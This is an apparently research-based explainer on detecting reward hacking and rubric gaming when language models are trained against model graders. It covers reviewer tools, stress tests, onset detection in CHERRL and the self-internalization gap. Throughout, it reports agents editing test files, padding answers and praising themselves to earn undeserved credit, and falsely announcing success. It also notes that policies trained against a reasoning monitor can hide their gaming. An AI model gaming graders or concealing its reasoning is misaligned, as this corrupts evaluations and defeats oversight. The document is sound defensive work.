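None of these cases involves a rubric, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents game one. Reviewing rubric-graded work is also harder, because settling a dispute over a criterion may require interpreting a sentence, while an agent's use of the intended vulnerability is a matter of fact.

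The methods are easier to transfer. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that follow simple rules, such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People then read the flags and refine the instructions. Overzealous reviewers raise many false alarms, but people can see and remove those, whereas they may never learn of a case that no reviewer flagged.

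CAISI ran several reviewer models independently and paid special attention to cases where they disagreed. These cases were often on the borderline of a rule, so the staff rewrote rules that were unclear. With a rubric, for example, reviewers might disagree about whether opening an answer with a bulleted summary is gaming. The developer could then specify that a summary counts as gaming only if the text below it lacks the content the summary describes.

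Once the instructions were settled, CAISI continued to combine the reviewers' scores. Combining them gives a degree of confidence for each case instead of a yes or no, and reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.

Extra context also made the reviewers more reliable. They had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the outcome. On the security tasks, they flagged legitimate solutions as unintended much less often once they could read the intended solution. They did best with benchmark-specific examples of what to flag and what not to flag. Someone reviewing rubric-graded reports could supply similar examples, including a long report that deserves its high score.

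Some of the false alarms came from imprecise rules given to the agents. On CVE-Bench, CAISI forbade agents to look up additional details of a vulnerability, but considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. Stating the rules more precisely reduced the false alarms. But clear rules don't necessarily change what agents do. In *BAITBENCH*, adding a rule about validity to the task prompt lowered GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking from 62.2% to 37.8%, but the rates of the other six agents changed by less than 10 percentage points, within the margin of error.

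People at CAISI checked every case of successful cheating it reported. The automated reviewers made this practical by giving the numbers of the suspicious messages. CAISI also stored people's verdicts so that it could test later versions of the tool against them. HackBench goes further and requires the reviewer to list the exact commands that constitute the hack, which Li and colleagues compare with checked labels. A reviewer that flags the right run for the wrong reason therefore gets no credit. Human checks of flagged cases remove false alarms but don't recover missed cases, so CAISI's rates are lower bounds.

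The reviewers also found many attempts that failed. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the test files, but the scoring system restores those files before grading, so the edits had no effect. A reviewer that sees only the transcript could mistake the edit for the reason the agent passed. Developers should therefore record attempts and successes separately, because any attempt is evidence about the agent's behaviour, but only a successful one means the score is wrong.

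CAISI suggests that where rule-breaking is common, an evaluator could make the reviewer part of the scoring and count violations as failures. This makes the published scores fairer. But once a developer trains or selects agents on those scores, the reviewer becomes part of the first grader.

### Changing an answer and watching the score

A stress test relies less on one model's opinion than a reviewer's verdict does, because it alters an answer in a known way and checks whether the first grader's score changes as it should. One version changes only the surface of the answer, so the score should stay the same, while the other damages the substance but keeps the surface, so the score should fall.

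*RubricRobustness* takes the second approach. It starts with answers that a grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. The table shows these changes, and a harmless rewording, applied to the short tick answer about tweezers and washing, which scores 0.6.

| Change to the answer | Correct new score | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
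| Reword every sentence but keep the advice | 0.6 | Any other score means the grader reacts to style |
| Reverse the advice about tweezers | 0.2 | A higher score suggests that the grader matches the topic, not the claim |
| Delete the advice about tweezers | 0.2 | A higher score means credit for something absent |
| Reverse the advice about washing the bite | 0.6 | No change, because no criterion covers washing |
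| Add a page about the life cycle of ticks | 0.6 | A higher score means that padding earns false credit |

The fourth row shows that a stress test can reveal a rubric gap as well as a grader failure. The answer is worse, but even a perfect grader would give it the same score. The last row also shows a rubric gap if the score stays at 0.6, because readers would find the padded answer worse but the rubric has no criterion against padding.

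Testing the first grader in this way shows what a policy could exploit. To check whether the policy has exploited it, a developer can apply the same change to answers from before and after optimization. Suppose removing the headings and opening summaries lowers the average score of the early answers from 0.50 to 0.48 and that of the late ones from 0.80 to 0.60 (invented figures). The policy gained 0.30 on the original answers and 0.12 on the stripped ones, so 0.18 of its gain depended on presentation. People can then read the answers to decide whether that presentation was useful.

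Scores also vary by chance. When Roy and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare the same pairs of answers five times, at least one of the five verdicts differed from the majority in 14% to 38% of pairs, depending on the rubric. A developer should therefore also grade the unchanged answers several times and look for score changes larger than this variation.

Criteria can also be tested by rewording them. Roy and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each criterion and compared DeepSeek-V3's results under each version. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across rubrics, where 1 would mean the wording did not affect the ranking. If a small change in wording alters a verdict, a disputed credit may reflect the criterion's phrasing rather than the answer.

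The method's main weakness is that the model editing an answer may drop or add a fact, in which case the score should change. Some surface features also make an answer more useful. Numbered steps help someone who is removing a tick, so turning them into a dense paragraph makes the answer worse. Someone has to check a sample of the edited answers before drawing conclusions from the scores.

### Tricks that no one listed

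Reviewers are most likely to find the patterns that their instructions describe. Roy and colleagues gave their verifier a list of red flags, several of which closely match strategies they assigned to the attacking model. The verifier's 84% recall may therefore overestimate how well it would detect tricks missing from that list. A warning also doesn't guarantee detection. Liu and colleagues rewrote their grading prompt several times to target one policy's strategy, and their second grader still missed it.

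*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a more demanding test. Its reviewers receive a general description of reward hacking, a list of manipulative behaviours and an account of how the evaluation works, but they aren't told which hack is available in that environment. They rate each response from 0 to 10. Each reviewer gets its own threshold for each environment because reviewers use different parts of the scale. If one reviewer gave most hacks a 5 and another gave them an 8, a common threshold of 7 would make the first appear unable to detect most hacks.

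A reviewer can also work without a list. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), a model reads a group of agent runs from a collection of 517, picks out those that show reward hacking and describes the behaviour in its own words. Claude Opus 4.5 then checks whether the description matches the known labels. Reading several runs together helps the reviewer see what is normal for the task, which it can't learn from one run.

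Reading answers together matters even more when the gaming is a habit. In a single answer about ticks, "Stay attentive to your health in the weeks that follow" looks like a kind remark. The same sentence is much more suspicious if it ends 400 of 500 answers, including answers about diet and sunburn. But if every answer in a group has the habit, none stands out. The developer should mix in answers from before optimization, without saying which are which, and ask the reviewer what distinguishes the two sets. Counting the phrases that became more common may reveal the habit with less work.

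Reviewing everything is expensive, so developers may want to filter the work first. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, compares model reviewers with held-out tests, which the agent can't see. On problems with unambiguous instructions, no outright reward hack passed all the tests, so running them first could reduce the number of calls to a reviewer. The filter was less reliable for heuristic solutions, which work on many cases without solving the general problem, because some of them passed the held-out tests. The benchmark's limitations may also partly explain the filter's success on outright hacks.

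Reviewing only high-scoring answers also misses some gaming. Some agents in *EvilGenie* tried to game the visible tests and still failed some of them, so a study of only the successful runs would have missed those attempts. Similarly, in rubric grading, an answer can get false credit on three criteria and still have a low total. A developer who wants to limit the number of reviews should therefore select individual credited criteria, especially those with large weights, and not just answers with high totals.

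### Reading the policy's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can read that too, which may settle a question the answer leaves open. For example, the vague sentence in the tick answer would no longer look accidental if the policy's reasoning included "there is probably a criterion about aftercare, so a general line should be enough".

Reasoning that shows no plan to game the rubric is much weaker evidence, because a policy can game a rubric without planning to. A plausible justification in the reasoning may also mislead the reviewer about a bad answer. To check for this, a developer can have the same reviewer judge a sample of answers with and without the reasoning, then have people examine the cases where the verdict changed.

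Training can make the reasoning less informative still. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning and lowers the reward whenever it mentions the rubric. The policy can recover the same reward by giving up the gaming or by continuing it without mentioning the rubric. After enough training, the reviewer might find no sign of gaming in the reasoning, even though the answers still get credit they don't deserve. A developer who wants to use reasoning as evidence should therefore show it only to graders that don't affect the reward.

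This separation may not be enough. The LessWrong post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes experiments with language-model monitors and with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Training against a monitor sometimes made a probe less accurate, even though the probe wasn't used in the training, and the reverse also happened. The researchers call these results preliminary. They recommend relying on a held-out measure only if there is evidence or a theoretical reason to expect it to stay accurate through training. For a reviewer that reads reasoning, a developer could get such evidence by planting known cases of gaming at several points in training and checking whether the reviewer still finds them.

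## Finding when gaming began during training

A policy usually improves before gaming takes over, so a training run that ended badly may still contain a good checkpoint. For example, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost some of that gain by step 450. A developer who knows when gaming began also knows which answers to read, because a new habit is easiest to recognise by comparing answers from shortly before and after it appeared.

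Gaming can begin long before the reference score peaks. A policy can learn to pad its answers during the same hundred steps in which it learns to mention the tweezers, and the reference score keeps rising as long as the real improvements outweigh the damage. The peak is therefore better for choosing which checkpoint to keep, while the onset of gaming is better for choosing which answers to read.

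### No signal to stop from the first grader

In each of the four training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the first grader's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. A developer relying on that score would have trained each run to the end. With the strong GPT-OSS-120B as the first grader, this would have done little harm, because the reference score also peaked late. With the weak GPT-4o-mini, the reference score peaked around the middle of the run, and the first grader's score showed no sign of the change.

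Regrading with a panel can find the peak, but it requires running three strong models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no grader.

### The self-internalization gap

During training the policy reads only the question. If it learns to do what the rubric asks, its ordinary answers should come to resemble the answers it would write with the rubric in front of it. The measure tracks this resemblance in four steps:

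1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's question, and have it write several answers to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the probability that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the probability that the same policy assigns to the same answer.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the first probability from that of the second, and average over all the answers.

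A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Long answers would have tiny probabilities just because they are long, so the calculation uses the average logarithm per token. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_L$, this is:

$$\ell=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\log p_m$$

The gap at training step $t$ is then:

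$$\Delta(t)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{without}}_{ij}-\ell^{\text{with}}_{ij}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $K$ is the number of answers to each. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts and 10 answers to each, so each checkpoint required 3,000 answers.

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.4, so removing the rubric multiplies the probability of a typical token by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, the factor is about 0.90, and the rubric has much less effect on what the policy writes.

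The gap is normally below zero because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers, so they fit that condition best. With its sign flipped, the gap is a length-adjusted estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In the tick example, a policy that can see the rubric tells the reader to watch for a rash and a fever. If the policy learns during training to give that advice without seeing the rubric, the sentence becomes more probable without the rubric and the gap closes. If it instead learns to write "Stay attentive to your health in the weeks that follow", the specific sentence becomes no more probable, and the gap stops closing even though the first grader's score rises.

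In both runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training and then levelled off or widened again. In both runs with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept closing until the last checkpoint. The correlation between the gap and the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run, but any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is more informative, and in all four runs the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak.

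A 100-step error in choosing when to stop can make little difference to the reference score. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350, so the position of its peak depended partly on chance. Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated how much reference score a developer would lose by following each signal in medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The loss was at most 0.13% when stopping at the gap's peak and between 0.45% and 1.81% when following the first grader. With the largest policy, the reference score was still highest at the final checkpoint, step 400, and stopping at the gap's peak would have ended training 75 steps too early.

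The gap could also close because answers written with the rubric in view got worse during training, even if ordinary answers didn't improve. To rule this out, the researchers had the panel grade rubric-guided answers at ten checkpoints of each run with GPT-4o-mini. These answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. Growing length doesn't explain the result either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

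The measure can't show which criteria the policy is gaming, because it produces one number for the whole test set. It also can't show whether the rubric is sound, because a policy that fully internalized a flawed rubric would get a perfect result. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap closed steadily while the policy moved towards answers that the panel, when not using the rubric, judged worse than the base model's.

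A developer also can't be sure that the gap has peaked until it has results from several later checkpoints. The calculation needs token probabilities, which a developer has for its own policy but may not have for an agent built on another company's model. With only one run of each kind, it is uncertain how reliably the two peaks coincide.

### CHERRL, a test bed with a known flaw

A method for finding the onset is hard to test on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows the right answer. In June 2026, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers add a known bias to the grader and watch the policy discover it. The reward is:

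$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the score from an ordinary rubric grader. A second model checks the answer for one feature, such as praise of the answer itself, and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The bonus, $\alpha$, was 0.5 in the main experiments, so an answer that scored 0.6 on the rubric would get 1.1 if it contained such praise.

Both graders ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, so that a difference between models couldn't explain the results. The clean score is therefore not an independent grade. Any mistakes Qwen3.5-27B makes in applying a rubric affect both the clean score and the reward, so a policy could exploit them without widening the difference between the two. The researchers first called the clean score "gold" and later described it as a working reference. Two of them graded answers from 24 training steps by hand,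 using the same rubrics, and their grades differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers combine two signals to find when gaming began. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between the biased and clean scores at a training step. The two scores differ only by the bonus $\alpha$, so the gap equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that receive it. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five gets the bonus. The second signal is how often the shortcut, detected with fixed text patterns, appears among answers with a reward of at least 0.99. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter this group, so the shortcut becomes noticeable there early.

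The researchers smooth both signals over five steps and find the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. Three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the shortcut (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) give 12 candidate onsets. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest form an interval around it. The definition does not require the clean score to fall, so the onset marks when the shortcut becomes established rather than when quality starts to decline.

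The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained on data from either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Four biases on two datasets gave eight settings, and gaming appeared in six of them.

| Dataset | Bias | Shortcut that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
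| HealthBench | Lexical | Closing phrase such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Rigid three-part structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Closing claim that the answer meets the user's need | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Postscript declaring that the answer complies | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
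| VerInstruct | Tone | Polite or reassuring closing | No gaming | | |
| HealthBench | Format | Rigid structure | No gaming | | |

The width of the interval shows how much the date depends on the choice of threshold. On HealthBench, the shift to "feel free" was so sudden that all 12 candidates fell within four steps. The three-part format spread gradually, and its candidates are up to 142 steps apart, so a range of steps describes its onset more accurately than a single date. This format was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded in 66% of attempts at this format and at least 95% of attempts at each of the others.

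Gaming also made the policies worse at their tasks. The policy trained on HealthBench scored 47.4 on that benchmark without a bonus for self-praise and 36.1 with one. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 without the bonus and 23.7 with it. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, would not have revealed this decline, because the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 there and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the self-praising policy's habits suited the model that grades Arena-Hard.

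### Why some gaming starts early

The last column of the table measures whether the shortcut tended to accompany good answers before gaming began. The researchers took answers from the first 60 steps, counted those with a clean score above 0.5 as good, and calculated an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{good})\,/\,\bigl(1-P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{good})\bigr)}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{not good})\,/\,\bigl(1-P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{not good})\bigr)}$$

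If 20% of good answers and 30% of the others contain the shortcut, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common in good answers.

Shortcuts with lower ratios generally took longer to become common. This is probably because training on the rubric already favours good answers, which also makes anything that tends to come with them more common. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so the ordinary reward discouraged it until the bonus outweighed that effect.

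The pattern rests on only six runs, and further results weaken it. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Gaming began earlier with the larger bonus, at step 70 instead of 133 for the lexical bias on HealthBench and at step 262 instead of 316 for the format bias on VerInstruct. At both bonus sizes, the format run had the higher odds ratio but the later onset, although *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the link between ratio and onset as robust to these changes. The two runs used different datasets, which may explain the exception, but the ratio alone doesn't predict when gaming begins.

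The ratio also doesn't measure how common a shortcut is. A shortcut that appears in 0.1% of good answers and 0.1% of the others has a ratio of 1, but the policy may produce it too rarely to learn from it. The researchers say rarity is probably why two of their eight settings showed no gaming.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency on mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Their graders had real weaknesses, such as sometimes accepting the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each of 14 worthless patterns ($p$) and how often the grader accepted it ($f$). The expected number of rewarded cases per training step, which they call exposure, is:

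$$\text{exposure}=n\,p\,f$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers per step, which was 256 in the experiments. Of the 36 runs in the main set, 12 led to gaming, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the grader accepted most often was the first to take hold in only six of them.

Exposure also predicted when gaming began. Lyu and colleagues set the onset at the point where the rate of wrong answers that showed the pattern and were accepted by the grader had risen by at least five percentage points, and was still at least that high at the next check, 10 steps later. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time. Before each onset, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern. In nine further runs where the predicted pattern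 took hold first, the onset fell within a range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

A developer could make a similar estimate for a rubric. If 2% of a policy's answers contain a vague sentence about aftercare and the first grader accepts it 60% of the time, about three answers would get false credit in each step of 256 answers. The estimate would give only a rough warning, because a false credit on one criterion changes a rubric score less than an accepted wrong answer changes a mathematics score.

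Gaming develops faster on difficult prompts. Lyu and colleagues found it only on problems that the policy could rarely solve. When most answers in a group fail, an accepted trick scores far above the group's average, so its effect on training is about 2.6 times as large as on the easy problems. If the same holds for rubrics, a developer should first look for the onset of gaming on prompts where the policy scores poorly.

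The experiments used one small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had to plant the patterns in it by fine-tuning because it almost never produced them naturally. Exposure also predicted only the first pattern to take hold. In three runs, another pattern that the grader accepted more often took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end of training, so a developer who finds one onset should keep looking for others.

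### Searching the training record for the onset

In a real run, nobody has a clean score to compare with the reward. The CHERRL researchers therefore built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that uses tools to search saved training data. It can read the training step, the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the overall reward, rescaled to a maximum of 1, but not the clean score, the bonus, the reference onset or the text patterns that define the shortcut.

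| Group of tools | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Reads answers from chosen steps |
| Analyze | Looks for words and features that go with high rewards |
| Compute | Writes and runs its own Python programs |
| Reason | Records hypotheses, revises them and issues an alert |

The agent first samples answers from the beginning, middle and end of training to see what has changed. It then picks a possible shortcut, measures how common it is at widely spaced steps, and looks more closely between the two steps where it becomes common. Its alert gives a step, the evidence and why it chose that step. If the evidence doesn't support any hypothesis, the agent can finish without an alert.

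In one successful search of the HealthBench lexical run, the agent found that late answers often ended with "feel free" and counted the phrase across the run. It then scanned the steps where the phrase became common and reported step 91, which matched the reference onset exactly. In an early trial, a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, found the gaming in the VerInstruct lexical run but not when it began. It compared mainly the first and last steps and reported the last, step 631, although the shortcut had taken hold around step 116.

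People can use the same procedure without an agent. For a run of 600 steps, someone could count how often a suspicious phrase appears at seven steps spaced 100 apart, then repeatedly halve the interval in which it becomes common until the range is narrow enough. This takes about 14 counts instead of 600. Random variation can mislead the search, but checking several steps on either side of the result can guard against this. The phrase should be rare before the onset, become more frequent during it, and remain common afterwards.

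### How accurate the dates were

The researchers ran the agent with two models, Qwen3.5-plus and the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which received the same files and could write programs but had none of the specialised tools. They also tested two step-wise monitors based on Qwen3.5-plus. These read three answers, including the policy's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. One monitor also received the rewards.

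The next table gives the reported onset for each method, averaged over any repeated trials. HB stands for HealthBench and VI for VerInstruct.

| Method | Tone, HB | Lexical, HB | Lexical, VI | Format, VI | Self-praise, HB | Self-praise, VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 68 | 91 | 116 | 301 | 460 | 478 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 75 | 86 | 132 | 383 | 454 | 482 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 83 | 76 | 157 | 385 | 459 | 489 |
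| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 91 | 96 | 220 | 341 | 474 | 490 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 68 | 93 | 218 | 437 | 446 | 463 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 90 | 110 | 151 | 121 | 450 | 470 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 101 | 100 | 150 | 331 | 158 | 490 |
| Step-wise monitor | Missed | Missed | 169 | 283 | Missed | 332 |
| Step-wise monitor with rewards | Missed | Missed | 190 | 263 | Missed | 290 |

The researchers measure two errors. For a reported step $\hat t$, a reference onset $t_{\text{ref}}$ and an interval from $a$ to $z$, they are:

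$$d_{\text{point}}=|\hat t-t_{\text{ref}}|,\qquad d_{\text{interval}}=\max(a-\hat t,\;0,\;\hat t-z)$$

For the VerInstruct format run, the detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus put the onset at step 383. The reference onset is step 301, so the point error is 82 steps, out of the agent's total of 120 across runs. The interval error is zero because step 383 falls within the interval of 301 to 443. The estimate is still reasonable, since the behavior spread so gradually.

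The table below totals the errors across all six runs. The last two columns come from four of the runs. The spread is the square root of the average variance between trials, or roughly how far a single trial is from the mean.

| Method | Total point error | Total interval error | Runs missed | Spread between trials (steps) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | 8 | $0.05 |
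| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | Not reported | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | 8 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | 7 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | 14 | $0.46 |
| Step-wise monitor | 217 in 3 runs | 172 in 3 runs | 3 | 164 | $0.003 |
| Step-wise monitor with rewards | 300 in 3 runs | 255 in 3 runs | 3 | 119 | $0.003 |

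When the detection agent and Claude Code both used Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's specialised tools and search procedure reduced the interval error from 80 steps to 11 at about the same cost. Claude Code cost much more with Anthropic's own models, mainly because of their higher prices, since all these methods used between 1 and 2.5 million tokens per run.

Repeated trials can agree closely on when gaming began and still be wrong. Claude Code with Opus gave the most consistent estimates, yet it placed the onset of the format run at step 121, which was 180 steps too early. Its trials varied so little that it must have made much the same mistake each time. A search with a different model might have exposed the mistake, but repeating the search with the same model would not have.

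The monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. In each run, the shortcut was a new way of ending an answer. The monitors judged each step alone, so they couldn't detect that these endings had become routine. Adding the rewards didn't help. The monitors' precision was also limited by the 16 fixed steps, which are about 42 steps apart in a run of 631 steps.

The agent can correctly identify when gaming began but still misdescribe it. With Qwen3.5-397B, its estimate was within one step of when self-praise began on HealthBench, but it labelled the behaviour a format template. A developer who relied on that label and changed how the grader treats formatting would not have fixed the real weakness, so someone should read the answers that the alert cites.

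These tests may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar run. The early trial with Qwen3-235B-A22B used one of the six test runs, so at least some of the development used the same data as the evaluation. Each run contained a single bias with a large bonus, and most of the shortcuts were phrases or layouts that a program can count. False credits in ordinary rubric training are often less uniform. For example, when an answer gets credit for covering only one of two required points, the missing point differs from prompt to prompt, so there is no recurring phrase to search for. For gaming of that kind, a developer would do better to regrade saved answers criterion by criterion and look for the step at which false credits became more common.

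All six test runs also contained gaming, so the results don't show how often the agent raises a false alarm. The researchers published training curves but no detector results for the two settings in which the policy never adopted the shortcut. Before trusting an alert, a developer could run the agent on those settings, or on a run in which a second grader confirmed most of the gain, to see whether it falsely reports an onset.

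## Writing rubrics that make gaming easier to catch

A rubric's wording affects how easily a policy can get undeserved credit and how clearly another grader's verdicts reveal it. These effects are separate. For example, a penalty for padding may stop a policy from padding, while splitting one criterion into three may leave the policy's behaviour unchanged but show which part of an answer got undeserved credit.

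### Rewriting a weak criterion

Suppose the tick rubric has a looser criterion in place of the one about a rash and a fever, also worth 3 points: "Gives clear and complete aftercare advice, such as symptoms to watch for." A first grader might accept "Stay attentive to your health in the weeks that follow." If a second grader rejects that sentence, nobody can say for certain which grader is wrong, because the criterion doesn't define complete advice. The developer could replace it with three criteria:

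| Criterion | Weight | What the grader must quote |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to watch for a rash | +1 | Words that mention a rash |
| Tells the reader to watch for a fever | +1 | Words that mention a fever |
| Tells the reader to see a doctor if either appears | +1 | Words that connect a symptom with seeing a doctor |

The vague sentence fails all three, so if a grader accepts it for any of them, a person can confirm the mistake in seconds.

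Putting one requirement in each criterion does more to reveal gaming than to prevent it. When a grader rejects the original criterion, the answer loses 3 points, but the verdict doesn't show what was missing. Separate verdicts might show that the answer covers the rash but not the doctor. Splitting the criterion also prevents graders from giving full credit for part of it, the mistake behind 36% of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. But it doesn't automatically reduce the total undeserved credit. If a grader wrongly accepts 20% of unmet criteria, an answer with no aftercare advice gains an average of 0.6 points whether the rubric has one criterion worth 3 points or three worth 1 each. The average falls only if the grader makes fewer mistakes on simpler criteria.

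When requirements belong together, a single criterion should require all of them. If a rubric has separate criteria for the right drug and the right dose, an answer that gives the right dose of the wrong drug gets half the points for dangerous advice.

Requiring graders to quote their evidence can help prevent gaming and detect it. A grader that has to quote the words about a fever is less likely to infer them from the context. A program can check that the quotation appears in the answer, and a person settling a disagreement can go straight to the passage. Mahmoud and colleagues required their graders to explain every verdict, and the graders still gave false credit, so a free-form explanation is not enough. The study didn't test quotations. A quotation isn't proof either, since a grader can copy a vague sentence accurately and still misjudge it.

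For an agent, the evidence should come from the record of its actions. A criterion about booking a flight should require a confirmation from the booking system, because the agent may announce success after the booking has failed.

Specific wording prevents a policy from earning points on every prompt with one habit, which a vague criterion like "well-organized" allows. It also leaves less room for reasonable disagreement between graders, so a second grader's rejection is more informative. But a specific criterion gives an attacker a precise target. For example, Roy and colleagues describe a criterion that requires an answer to base its claims on evidence. An attacker can imitate evidence with citations and technical vocabulary that don't support the claims.

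In one study, attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time on fairly specific criteria and 33.0% of the time on a set of abstract ones. One explanation it offers is that an abstract criterion such as helpfulness fits so many kinds of answer that the attacker struggles to find a clear violation. If so, the rate is lower partly because gaming is harder to identify under abstract criteria, not because there is less of it.

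### Penalties for errors and padding

None of the three new criteria covers the false claim that Lyme disease is viral. Suppose the developer adds one with a weight of −3: "Makes a false claim about ticks, the diseases they carry or their treatment." The largest possible total rises from 10 to 13. Under a correct reading, the scores change as follows:

| Answer | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
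|---|---|---|
| Tweezers and washing only | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| With the vague sentence and the false claim | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Blank page | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The penalty removes the reward for this kind of gaming, because the plain answer now scores higher than the misleading one. It also makes overlooking the claim a grading mistake, which a second grader using the same rubric can catch if it knows that Lyme disease is bacterial.

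Penalties favor answers that say little, since a blank page incurs none, and a rubric made up mostly of penalties could train a policy to avoid definite claims. A penalty for padding is also hard to apply consistently, because graders will often disagree about which background information a reader needs.

Most rubrics are far from having too many penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items, written for 500 prompts, by what the grader must check. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or specific formatting. Absence criteria require the grader to verify that a claim is correct or that unwanted content is missing.

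| | Presence criteria | Absence criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight | 90.2% | 8.6% |
| Satisfied before training | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| Satisfied after training | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Change | +14.9 points | −2.0 points |
| Share of weight on HealthBench | 76.1% | 22.5% |

(The model left the remaining 1.1% of the weight uncategorized.)

Multiplying each change by its share of the weight gives a rough idea of the incentives. The presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the score, and the absence criteria took away about 0.2. Even if the trained policy had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, for a net gain of about 9.

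Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. A policy can then meet factual criteria with lists of unchecked claims, safety criteria with stock disclaimers, and style criteria with heavy formatting. This would fit their finding that graders who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

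They warn that the analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that the imbalance caused the decline in quality. Testing that would require training two policies that differ only in how much weight the rubric gives to penalties, the kind of experiment they list as a next step.

### Repairing rubrics with attacks

A developer can look for weaknesses in a rubric before a policy exploits them. Roy and colleagues, whose attacking model and verifier were described earlier, used successful attacks to improve the criteria. For each criterion, they gave a language model examples of right and wrong verdicts, borderline answers and cases where graders disagreed. The model proposed a new wording using one or more of seven repairs. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

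| Repair | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Applies only if the user asked for code |
| Name something that earns no credit | Headings that add no meaning don't count as organization |
| Cap the score after a serious fault | At most 2 out of 5 if a checkable claim is false |
| Split a compound criterion | Separate criteria for helpfulness, accuracy and safety |
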